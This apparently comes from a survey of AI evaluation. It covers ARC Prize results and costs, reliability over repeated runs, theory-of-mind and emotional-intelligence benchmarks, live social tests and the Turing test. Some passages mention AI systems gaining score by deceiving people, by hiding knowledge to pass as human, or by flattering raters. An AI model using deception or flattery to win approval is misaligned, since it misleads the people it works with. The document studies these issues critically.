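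ARC Prize released the 2026 results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the private puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner, according to Faisal. Four teams passed 85%, the target that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had set. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

These scores are high for such small computers. The previous winner had spent about $0.20 per puzzle, so the rise from 24% to 91% did not come from spending on Astra's scale. Some of the progress came from better open models and from methods for fitting them onto limited hardware. Frieder's entries, which scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the public leaderboards, use a Qwen model with 176 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At 16 bits each, these would fill 352 gigabytes. Frieder removed parts of the model and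 stored much of the rest at three bits per parameter. At three bits each, all 176 billion would fill about 66 gigabytes.

The limits apply only to the test, however, so entrants can train their systems for as long as they like beforehand. They also start from models that large companies have already spent heavily on. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* separates the Kaggle entries from systems that play the public games through commercial models with no spending limit. A Kaggle score of 72.56% and a commercial-model score of 100% were achieved on different games and with different budgets.

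*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a solver with no neural network. It searches for a short program that explains a puzzle's examples, guided by hand-written detectors for basic ideas such as movement and counting. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Each puzzle cost $0.000035, so 120 puzzles cost less than half a cent.

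AlexNot's score is close to the 12.64% that came third in the 2025 contest, at less than a five-thousandth of the winner's cost per puzzle. But the contest used private puzzles, and the cost does not include the knowledge, or "priors" in Chollet's terms, that Case and Danger wrote into the program. Combined with the 2025 winner's system, AlexNot scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, so it evidently solves some puzzles that the neural network does not solve.

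mvakde took almost the opposite approach, with a small neural network trained from scratch on ARC puzzles. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 set after an hour and a half on one graphics card. The 67 cents in the title covers both training and testing, whereas the costs on ARC Prize's plots leave out what developers spend on training language models. The network learns from the examples of all the test puzzles together, without seeing the answers. When mvakde trained it on each puzzle separately, the score fell to 20%, which supports critics who said that the original result depended on an unrealistic advantage. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored only 7%.

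### Repeating the test

A model can answer the same question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, so a single run may be misleading. If a system has a probability *p* of success on each try, and the tries are independent, then:

chance of passing all *n* tries = *pⁿ*

A system that answers a prompt correctly 95% of the time has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of answering it correctly ten times in a row. DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly announced in November, has 544 prompts. A system with 95% accuracy on each would answer about 326 of them correctly on all ten tries.

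Real failures are rarely so evenly spread. Another system might always answer the same 95% of prompts correctly and always fail the rest. It would also average 95%, but it would pass all ten tries on about 517 prompts. One run of the exam could not distinguish the two systems. The difference matters to users because the second system's failures are predictable, so a company could stop giving it those jobs.

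Testers can also repeat a task and report the best result, but this doesn't measure reliability. A system with a 50% chance of success will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries, but it has only about a one in a thousand chance of succeeding all ten times. The first figure is useful if an easy check can pick out the right answer, as when a computer verifies a proof. The second is more relevant for an AI system that books flights.

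Even ten successes in a row don't establish that a system is highly reliable, because a system with a 74% success rate would manage that about 5% of the time. To rule out a success rate below 99% with 95% confidence, a tester would need 299 successes in a row. Testers can afford that many runs of a one-line prompt but not of ARC-AGI-3, where ten repeats of Astra's 99.9% run would cost about $188,000. They can instead repeat a sample of the games and publish the range of scores.

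### Conditions to report

A reader needs the following details to interpret a score or repeat the test:

- **Model:** the exact version, the date and the reasoning effort. If the tester tried six levels of effort, publish all six results.
- **Harness:** what it keeps, summarises and deletes, and which tools it provides. Put its name beside the score in every table.
- **Comparison runs:** the same model in a plain harness, and an older model in the same harness.
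- **Tasks:** whether they were public, semi-private or private, and whether the developers had tuned the system on them.
- **Computing:** new input, discounted input and output tokens as separate figures, along with the hardware and running time.
- **Price:** the total bill, the cost per task and the date of the price list. State whether the bill includes training.
- **Limits:** any cap on moves, time or spending, and how the tester scored unfinished tasks. ARC Prize's leaderboard marks missing answers as wrong.
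- **Repeats:** the number of tries, the spread of results, and whether the headline score is the average, the best or the share of tasks passed every time.
- **Human baseline:** the time, tools and pay that people had, and whether they could take notes.

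## Testing whether a system understands minds and emotions

A system can do well at most puzzles, games and office tasks without working out what anyone else believes or feels. Proposed measures of general intelligence differ sharply in how much weight they give to this kind of social understanding.

### The weight of social ability

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others believe, want, intend or feel. *A Definition of AGI* gives it 2 of the 100 points in its ten-domain AGI score, a fifth of the points for on-the-spot reasoning. The paper has no separate social domain because it treats interpersonal skills as spread across the ten. It places cognitive empathy, or understanding what someone feels, under common sense, and recognising the emotion in a face under image captioning. A sample question about which of several voices sounds angriest counts towards speed.

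A system with no theory of mind could therefore score 98%. If the grader also withheld both points for common sense, the system could still score 96%. The researchers gave the ten domains equal weight to favour breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. Spreading social skills out also makes a social weakness hard to see, because a low mark for captioning could come from misreading faces or miscounting objects.

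CHC theory doesn't require this arrangement. In *Emotional Intelligence Is a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (2014), Carolyn MacCann and colleagues gave students tests of emotional and other abilities and found that emotional intelligence fitted the model as another broad ability, on the same level as reasoning or acquired knowledge.

DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* includes social cognition as one of its ten faculties. This faculty covers social perception (reading faces, voices and body language), theory of mind, and social skills such as cooperation and negotiation. The researchers include it because they expect a system with poor social understanding to handle complex interactions with people badly. They report its percentile separately, so a poor social result remains visible even when the system reasons very well.

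Because the faculty is so broad, scores can be hard to interpret. A system may fail a negotiation because it misjudged the other side or because it forgot their first offer, and the tester can't tell which from the score alone. The social skills also include persuasion and deception, which the researchers note could be harmful, so a system could raise its score by getting better at deceiving people.

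### The false-belief task

The usual test of theory of mind in children is the false-belief task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the development of this ability between the ages of three and seven. The best-known version goes like this:

> Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back. Where will Sally look for her marble?

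The right answer is the basket. A child who says "the box" has answered from their own knowledge of where the marble is. Sally's belief has to be false for the test to work, because if Anne had left the marble alone, the child could give the right answer without thinking about Sally. Testers also ask where the marble is now and where it was at the start, so that they don't mistake poor memory for a poor theory of mind.

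As *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, the Sally-Anne test assumes that only children with a developed theory of mind can pass it. That assumption is doubtful for a language model, which has probably read the story and its answer many times.

### Early results and their critics

In February 2023 the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski released a preprint called *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. It reported that the latest version of GPT-3 solved 93% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as nine-year-old children. In one task, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside and has never seen the bag before. The model correctly predicted that she would believe it contained chocolate.

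Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied within weeks with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, and the model still predicted that she would believe the label. It made the same prediction when he changed the story so that Sam couldn't read.

Kosinski's final version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), scored models more strictly, giving credit for a task only if the model also solved several closely matched stories, including ones in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4 solved 75% of the 40 tasks, about the level of six-year-olds, and GPT-3.5 solved 20%.

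James Strachan and colleagues made a broader comparison between language models and 1,907 people in *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (2024). GPT-4 matched or beat the people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but did badly at recognising a faux pas, as when a guest insults some curtains without knowing that the host has just bought them. Meta's LLaMA2 beat people on that test. Follow-up questions showed that GPT-4 had usually inferred that the speaker didn't know, but didn't state this without proof. LLaMA2 seemed to answer by default that people didn't know things, which happened to be right in the faux pas stories.

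### Knowing what someone knows and predicting what they do

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can use what they infer about a person. Each of its 1,147 stories has two sentences. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model then answers three questions. Is Mary likely to know about the mould? Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? If she paid, was that reasonable?

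The right answers are that she doesn't know, that she will pay, and that paying was reasonable. Each question has two options, so guessing would give about 50%. These are results for five of the 21 models:

| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
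| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Guessing on a two-way question would give a score of about 50%, so a score of 15% means the model must be making a consistent mistake. It is probably judging Mary as if she knew what the reader knows. GPT-4o's reasoning about another story supports this. In that story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox but doesn't know there is a venomous snake inside. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour would put safety first, and predicted that the neighbour would call animal control instead of offering to help carry the box.

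Reminding a model of its own answer to the first question helped a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment. With the same reminder, GPT-4o scored only 42.2% on judgment. Gu and colleagues also told three models to think step by step, but this helped less, and none of them reached 40% on judgment.

The first column is weaker evidence than it looks. Gu and colleagues designed every story around someone who doesn't know the key fact, so the right answer to the first question is always "no", and a model with LLaMA2's habit would get full marks. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) found a sign of this problem in Jev, a model that chooses among listed options instead of writing text. Giving Jev its own answer to the first question raised its score on 200 behaviour questions from 65.0% to 88.5%, but replacing those answers with a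 fixed "no" led to exactly the same choices. The benchmark needs matching stories in which the person does know, perhaps because the chips are in a clear bag.

The AGI score's sample question for theory of mind is the one about whether Mary knows about the mould. GPT-5 received both points for theory of mind, although it got more than a third of SimpleToM's behaviour questions wrong.

### Whether the gap remains

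Small models still show the gap between identifying what people know and using that to predict or judge their actions. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) retested three small open models on SimpleToM. Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.4% on what people know, 28.9% on what they will do and 26.2% on whether their actions were reasonable. Gu and colleagues had reported 88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6% for the same model. The retest compared the probabilities the model gave to each option, which may explain part of the difference.

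As in the original study, a reminder helped, raising Llama's behaviour score to 63.2%. Showing Llama a solved example raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but cut its judgment score to 14.0%, a drop that an average of the two scores would have hidden.

GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, also had this gap. Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether they have it too.

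To earn the two points in the AGI score, a system also has to match human accuracy on two larger benchmarks. The pass marks are 87.5% on FANToM, which uses conversations that some participants partly miss, and 85.4% on ToMBench, a collection of varied social tasks. Chung and colleagues gave twelve models parts of nine benchmarks, including these two, and no model reached either mark. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 72.2% on FANToM and 73.8% on ToMBench.

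Those results are hard to trust. In the same study, GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, scored slightly higher overall than GPT-5.6 Luna. It also scored 55.2% on SimpleToM, where Gu and colleagues reported an average of 24.4%. If selecting different questions and changing the answer format can move a score by 30 points, a pass mark means little unless the tester keeps both constant.

### Beliefs about beliefs

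Harder questions put one belief inside another, as in "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" Psychologists call this a second-order question, and some tests go up to the fifth order.

A question about what one person thinks another believes can be easier than its wording suggests. If Amy and Ben both watch Carol put the cake in the cupboard, a model only has to remember that event to say what Amy believes and what she thinks Ben believes. If Ben then leaves and Amy sees Carol move the cake to the fridge, Amy believes the cake is in the fridge but thinks Ben believes it is in the cupboard. To answer correctly, the model now has to keep the two events separate.

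In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) define a question's *effective order* as the number of separate events it needs. It is 1 in the first story and 2 in the second. They found that only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in an older benchmark, Hi-ToM, had an effective order of 4. They also checked MoToMQA, the test behind a claim that language models have reached adult performance at this kind of reasoning, and found that no question above its third level needed a separate event for every layer.

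They then wrote 1,000 questions that do, and gave them to four models without letting the models reason first:

| Model | First order | Second order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 14.5% |

The models' average score on fourth-order questions rose from 20.0% to 60.5% with reasoning switched on, so the lower figure doesn't show the limit of current models. People in a small pilot study got 6.7% of the fourth-order questions right, but they couldn't reread the stories, while the models had access to the full text.

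These questions may have little to do with understanding people. When the researchers supplied correct records of who had seen what, a simple program answered all 90 questions in one set. The program only searches a list and has no understanding of people. Fourth-order questions are a good test of careful record-keeping, but a system could fail them and still work considerately with others, as most people apparently do.

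### Emotional intelligence and its answer keys

*Emotional intelligence* is the ability to perceive, understand and manage emotions, in oneself and in others. Some questionnaires have people rate their own emotional intelligence, but self-ratings are little use for testing a language model. Ability tests have people solve problems instead. In the best known, the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), test-takers identify the emotions a face shows and judge what would help in a difficult situation with a friend, among other tasks.

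Deciding which answers are right is difficult in emotion tests. The MSCEIT has two answer keys, one based on the answers of about 5,000 members of the public and the other on those of 21 emotion researchers. The answer key for the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding is based on psychologist Ira Roseman's theory that an emotion depends on how a person judges an event, including who caused it and whether they can still change the outcome.

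The keys usually agree, but they don't have to. Here is an invented item with invented results:

> Fog grounds Leo's flight, and he misses a job interview. The company offers him another date. What is he most likely to feel?

| Answer | Theory | Experts who chose it, out of 20 | Public who chose it, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Wrong | 4 | 520 |
| Frustration | Right | 7 | 300 |
| Sadness | Wrong | 9 | 140 |
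| Guilt | Wrong | 0 | 40 |

In Roseman's theory, anger requires someone else to blame, guilt requires a fault of one's own, and sadness goes with a loss one can't change. Nobody caused the fog and Leo can still have his interview, so the theory predicts frustration. The experts narrowly prefer sadness, and the public prefers anger.

A common scoring rule scores each answer by the share of experts, or of the public, who chose it. A system that answers "frustration" then scores 1 under the theory's key, 0.35 under the experts' and 0.30 under the public's. A system that answers "anger" scores 0 under the theory's key, 0.20 under the experts' and 0.52 under the public's, so it beats the first system only under the public's key.

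Majority opinion is the worst answer key for testing AI. Always giving the most popular answer earns the highest possible score, so someone who notices what only one person in ten notices loses marks for it. Language models may be very good at predicting the popular answer because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Experts can all make the same mistake, particularly if they share a culture. A key based on a theory can repeat the theory's errors, but testers can challenge its answers because the theory gives a reason for each one.

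### Language models as test-takers and test-writers

*Large Language Models Are Proficient in Solving and Creating Emotional Intelligence Tests* (2025), by Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro, reports how six language models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, performed on five ability tests. In one item, a colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is being praised for it. The answer scored as correct is for Michael to talk to his superior. The other options are to argue with the colleague, resent him in silence or steal an idea back.

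The models averaged 81% and people averaged 56%. The human average came from the tests' original validation studies, so people and models did not take the tests under the same conditions.

A model could lead the average person by 25 points without having better insight than people do, simply by giving the most popular answer every time. Suppose a test has ten items. On eight of them, 65% of people choose the answer scored as correct. On the other two, only 20% do, and most people choose the same wrong answer. The average person scores (8 × 65% + 2 × 20%) ÷ 10 = 56%, while someone who always gives the most popular answer scores 80%. To find out whether the models do better than that, a tester would have to look at the items that most people get wrong.

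The researchers also asked ChatGPT-4 to write new versions of the five tests, and gave the original and new versions to 467 people in total. The new tests were as difficult as the originals, but differed slightly in clarity, realism and some other qualities. Memorised answers could explain the 81% more easily than this result, because here the model had to invent situations and plausible wrong answers.

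People's scores on the old and new versions had a correlation of 0.46. One version therefore accounts for only about 21% of the variation in the other, though the researchers call the correlation strong. Short tests give imprecise scores, which lowers the correlation, but a psychologist still couldn't swap one version for the other and expect to rank people in the same order.

### Voices, faces and video

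Written items don't test the perception part of emotional intelligence, because the text already describes what happened. The Geneva Emotion Recognition Test, which Schlegel also helped to develop, uses 83 short video clips of actors expressing 14 emotions while speaking nonsense syllables, so the words contain no clues. The correct answer is the emotion the actor was trying to portray, so no vote is needed to decide it. However, acted anger may be easier to recognise than real anger.

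Zohar Elyoseph and colleagues (2024) gave two chatbots Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a test with 36 photographs of eyes and four descriptions for each. ChatGPT-4 got 26 right on one attempt and 27 on another, about the same as an average person. Google's Bard got 10 and 12, little better than the 9 expected from guessing. The photographs have been public for over twenty years, so training data may partly explain ChatGPT-4's result.

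Video has been harder for models. In *MMToM-QA* (2024), Chuanyang Jin and colleagues showed models a person searching for something at home and asked what the person wanted or believed. People answered about 93% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 with vision did no better than guessing. *EmoBench-M* (2025), by He Hu and colleagues, combines video, sound and text in 13 kinds of task, and the models tested also did worse than people. The gap has probably narrowed since then, because the latest models are much better at interpreting images, as the Gemini results on Wechsler-style picture questions showed.

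Test designers can easily check whether a test of emotional understanding needs its pictures and sound by also running it with transcripts alone. If a man says "Great, another meeting" in a flat voice, a system that has only the transcript might classify him as pleased, while one that has the recording should not. If a system scores as well with transcripts as with recordings, the test is measuring its reading comprehension.

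### Knowledge about emotions

An objection to written tests is that they measure what a system knows about emotions rather than how well it deals with them. A model that picks the right option for Michael may have learned the answer from workplace advice columns. People can have the same gap between knowledge and skill, since a manager may know how to calm an angry employee and still shout back.

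The standard reply is that psychologists also use only a person's test answers to infer how they handle emotions outside the test. If this inference is acceptable for a job applicant, it seems unfair to reject it for a machine.

The reply shows that written tests have some value, but people and language models still differ. People mostly learn about emotions by having them and by dealing with others, so their knowledge and practice develop together, if imperfectly. A language model can acquire the knowledge from text alone. SimpleToM also shows that, even within a written test, models can correctly answer a question about someone's mind and then fail to use that answer in the next question.

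Written questions also reveal that someone's mind or feelings matter. In a real situation, such as a conversation with a customer who is getting angry, a system has to notice this without being asked. Showing Jev the question about what a person knows, without any answer, raised its behaviour score on SimpleToM from 65.0% to 80.5%.

The kind of test needed depends on the job. Someone who wants help drafting an apology has already noticed that a friend is hurt, and needs a system that can identify what a good apology contains. A written test gives reasonable evidence of that ability. A system that answers telephone complaints must detect anger unprompted and respond well to it, and only a test with a live partner can show whether it does.

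## Testing social competence in live interaction

A system can answer every question about a colleague's beliefs correctly and still be hard to work with. In a real conversation, the other person reacts to what the system says, and an early mistake can affect the rest of the exchange. Several groups therefore test AI systems in live interaction with people, other models or simple programs.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

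*Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what a partner will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to choose actions that suit that partner. People who make a good prediction usually act on it, but a language model may not.

Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program that makes the same move every time. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. *Regret* is how far a player's average score per round falls short of the best possible average. Against a program that always plays rock, a player who always plays paper has a regret of 0, and one who moves at random has a regret of about 1.

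| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 predicted its opponent almost perfectly but scored little better than random play. Random play is the safe choice in game theory because no opponent can exploit it, but it misses easy wins against an opponent who has played rock fifty times in a row. When the researchers told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, what its partner would do next, its regret was still 0.24, about three times that of the simple program.

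The DeepSeek model, which reasons before it answers, showed the opposite pattern, playing very well but predicting badly. Neither ability therefore guarantees the other. The model played well only against some partners, and its regret rose to 0.91 when its rock-paper-scissors opponent reacted to its moves.

These models are all old or small, and a current model would probably have no trouble with an opponent that only plays rock. The method is still useful because it measures both prediction and adaptation with the same partner. Riemer and colleagues accept that prediction is enough for some jobs, such as when a manager asks a model how an employee will take bad news and then decides what to say.

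### Role-play with private goals

Rock-paper-scissors has three moves and no conversation. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *SOTOPIA*, created a much more open test, with 90 social scenarios and 40 characters who have personalities, jobs and secrets. In one scenario, someone is selling an antique chair for $100 on a patio. The buyer's instructions are to get it for $80, the seller's are to get $90, and neither can see the other's goal. They take turns to speak, gesture, act or leave, for up to 20 turns. A judge then scores each of them on seven dimensions:

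| Dimension | Range | A question about the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | Did the buyer get the chair for $80? |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Did the buyer behave like a real person with this character's personality? |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Did the buyer learn anything new and important? |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Did the buyer give away something private? |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Are the two on better or worse terms? |
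| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Did the buyer break a law or a social norm? |
| Financial benefit | −5 to 5 | Is the buyer better off? |

The overall score is the plain average of the seven scores, according to *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025). A buyer who learns the chair's history but doesn't buy it can therefore get the same overall score as one who buys it without learning anything. The goal score is easier to interpret, and most later work relies on it.

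On the 20 hardest tasks, people who played with other people averaged 6.15 for goal completion, while GPT-4 averaged 4.85 when it played with people. GPT-4 haggled poorly. When its target price was $454, it sometimes opened by offering $454, so the price could only go up, whereas a human buyer started at $400. The gap is probably larger than it would be on typical tasks, because the researchers picked these tasks for being difficult for GPT-4.

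Newer models score higher, but how much higher depends heavily on the partner. In *SocialRL* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 8.77 on the hard tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B as its partner, but only 6.95 with another copy of itself. On a related set of tasks, GPT-5.5 did better with its own copy, achieving 78.9% of its goals compared with 57.0% with a small partner. A capable partner may be harder to negotiate against but more helpful in a joint project. A goal score is hard to interpret unless the tester names the partner.

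Each SOTOPIA episode is also short. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) joined many episodes into a long history between the same characters. Models with a simple memory got lower goal scores as the history grew, while people continued to do well.

### Pleasant conversations and failed plans

SOTOPIA's judge rates the conversation, which can go well without achieving anything. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of Maya, who asks her colleague Leo for help with tomorrow's client pitch. "Don't worry, I'll take over" sounds kind but is the wrong answer if Maya can present and only wants someone to check her slides.

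The benchmark, HICO-Bench, has 180 scenarios of this kind. After talking, both players separately write down the plan they think they agreed on. A program checks that the two records match and that the plan fits both players' private circumstances. An AI judge then checks that the conversation supports the plan, for example that nobody claimed authority they lacked. Each scenario has two versions that differ in one private fact, such as whether Maya can attend, and no plan is right in both. A model that always makes the same generous offer will fail at least one version.

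| Model | Average goal rating, out of 10 | Plans that passed both checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.61 | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.63 | 76.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.75 | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.54 | 82.5% |

The judge rated these four models almost equally, and rated Luna above Gemini. Across all thirteen models tested, 36% of the conversations that the judge rated 8 or higher for goal completion failed the checks. The difference between Gemini and Astra is 4 conversations out of 240, which could easily be chance. Every model also had the same weak partner, Qwen3-8B, which passed 20.4% of the time when it was tested itself, so the partner may have caused some of the failures.

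### Games with unfamiliar partners

A system that cooperates well with copies of itself may do badly with strangers. Melting Pot, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, tests for this by separating the rules of a game from the group that plays it, so testers can put the same system among many different partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to language models. It adapts Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence by adding a wide range of partners to the wide range of environments.

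Each game has two modes. In a game where five friends choose a pub, for example, *visitor* mode places the tested agent with four players who have settled habits, to test whether it notices those habits and fits in. In *resident* mode, copies of the tested agent are the majority, to test whether they keep cooperating when a stubborn or selfish newcomer joins. Other games involve haggling over fruit, deciding whether to strike for higher wages, and negotiating an alliance between two villages.

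In a 2024 contest, 25 teams submitted agents without knowing the final scenarios or partners. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best), the average score was 0.426, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline. Scores were lower in games that required persuasion, negotiation or discouraging bad behaviour. Every team had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. This made the contest fair, but the results are a poor guide to current systems. Several teams reported that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, a gap that testing with unfamiliar partners is meant to reveal.

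*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tests parts of the skill separately in four smaller games. The games cover bluffing, converging on the same word as a partner, keeping and trusting promises, and judging how well a partner will understand a clue. A low score in one of these games is easier to diagnose than a low score in a strike scenario.

### Simulated homes

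*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has models control embodied agents in a virtual home. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms and send only a few messages, so it has to work out who needs to know what. In one task, the only agent that knew which table to use first wrote to a partner it could not reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to a partner it could reach. The researchers had discarded tasks that models failed even when every agent had all the information, so trouble carrying out the task itself is unlikely to be the main cause of such failures.

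After each task, the researchers also asked the agents what their partners knew. On the hard tasks, the seven models answered 45% of these questions correctly on average, but none completed any task in all three attempts. Comparing these two results exaggerates the gap, because the first is an average and the second requires success every time. Averaged over single attempts, Gemini Pro answered 63.3% of the questions correctly and completed 6.7% of the tasks, still a very large difference.

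The hard tasks were also designed for models to fail. A program wrote them using examples, 90% of which were tasks that leading models had already failed. For the standard tasks, 80% of the examples were failed tasks, and Gemini Pro completed 39.2% of the tasks but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly. So the results show that a model's ability to answer questions can differ from its ability to complete tasks, but not that models are always better at answering.

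*The Tong Test*, named after the Chinese character for "general", has a broader aim. Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) argue that a test of AGI needs both physical and social situations, such as a crying baby on the floor or a hundred-dollar bill beside spilled coffee. They propose five levels for each ability, based partly on child development, and a separate set of levels for values. To test values, they give the agent no goal and watch, for example, whether it moves a cup that stands dangerously close to the edge of a table.

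BIGAI, the Beijing institute that runs the test, publishes scores for eight household tasks in its *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System*. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with an average of 24.53. It scored 68.1 at choosing gifts, the most obviously social task, but 5.0 at jigsaw puzzles and 3.3 at understanding buttons. Without the gift task its average would be 18.3, so the low score mostly reflects trouble with objects and space. A second ranking, on BIGAI's *General Testing* page, uses tasks generated for each new home. OpenAI's o3 scored 67.70 on these tasks, and people scored 74.74. The top five in both rankings are models from 2025, so neither ranking shows how the best systems of late 2026 would do.

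### The Turing test

In Alan Turing's imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing's criterion was whether judges would be wrong as often as they are when a man imitates a woman. Many accounts instead say that a machine passes if judges are right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure comes from a prediction Turing made about the year 2000.

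For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-player version with 284 people. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. Some models received only basic instructions, while others also received the persona of a quiet 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses slang and usually replies in fewer than five words.

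| AI system | Games in which the judge chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with the persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without the persona | 21% |

If judges guess at random, every system scores about 50%, so a careless panel would pass even a weak imitation. ELIZA's low score shows that these judges could spot one.

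GPT-4.5 with the persona passed by a wide margin, with judges taking it for the human in 73% of games. They recognised the real person in only 27% of those games, but that doesn't mean the people lacked human intelligence, because the test measures how human someone seems. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Ignorance was one of the more reliable signs of a real person, so a model has to hide much of what it knows to pass.

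Jones and Bergen reject the idea that the models won through superficial tricks alone, since they had to seem more human than a real person in each game. That is a fair point, but a page of instructions about personality and style raised the same model's win rate by 37 percentage points. Passing shows that a system can stand in for a stranger in a short chat, but it is weak evidence that the system could comfort a friend or settle an argument between colleagues, because the games tested neither.

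Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, repeated the test in Finnish. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, because models are trained on less Finnish and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided. The model passed because this result did not differ significantly from chance, a standard that is easier to meet in a small study. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is always right, the judges scored 0.03, with a 95% range of roughly −0.30 to 0.36. A larger study might have found that they could tell the difference fairly often.

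### Partners, cultures and raters

The Finnish judges did worst when they relied on language, because they took slang as a sign of a real person. Capable people can also fail such tests. Segersven and Henttonen report from an earlier imitation study in Finland that second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in the country, found it hard to pass as majority Finns, though they evidently did not lack social competence. A test that scores conformity to one group's habits will give low marks to capable people from another group, and probably to AI systems too.

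The same problem affects any rating of manners. A direct refusal may seem honest to a judge in one country and rude to a judge in another. Testers can recruit judges from the culture where a scenario is set and publish each group's ratings separately.

Raters can also reward the wrong things. In SOTOPIA, GPT-4 used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people, and tended to repeat the other player's point before answering. One rater might see this as careful listening and another as padding. Flattery is harder to deal with, since a partner who enjoyed the agreement may sincerely give a high score.

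AI judges are cheap but may prefer their own style. In SOTOPIA, GPT-4 helped write the scenarios, played the characters and judged the results, and it ranked first on most dimensions. Human ratings showed a similar trend, so self-preference does not explain its lead. For characters played by models, GPT-4's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.71 on goal completion but only 0.22 on keeping secrets. When GPT-4 and the human raters disagreed, GPT-4 more often gave the higher score.

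Before trusting any judges, a tester should find out whether they agree with one another. Raw agreement is misleading because two judges who hand out mostly good marks will often agree by accident. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

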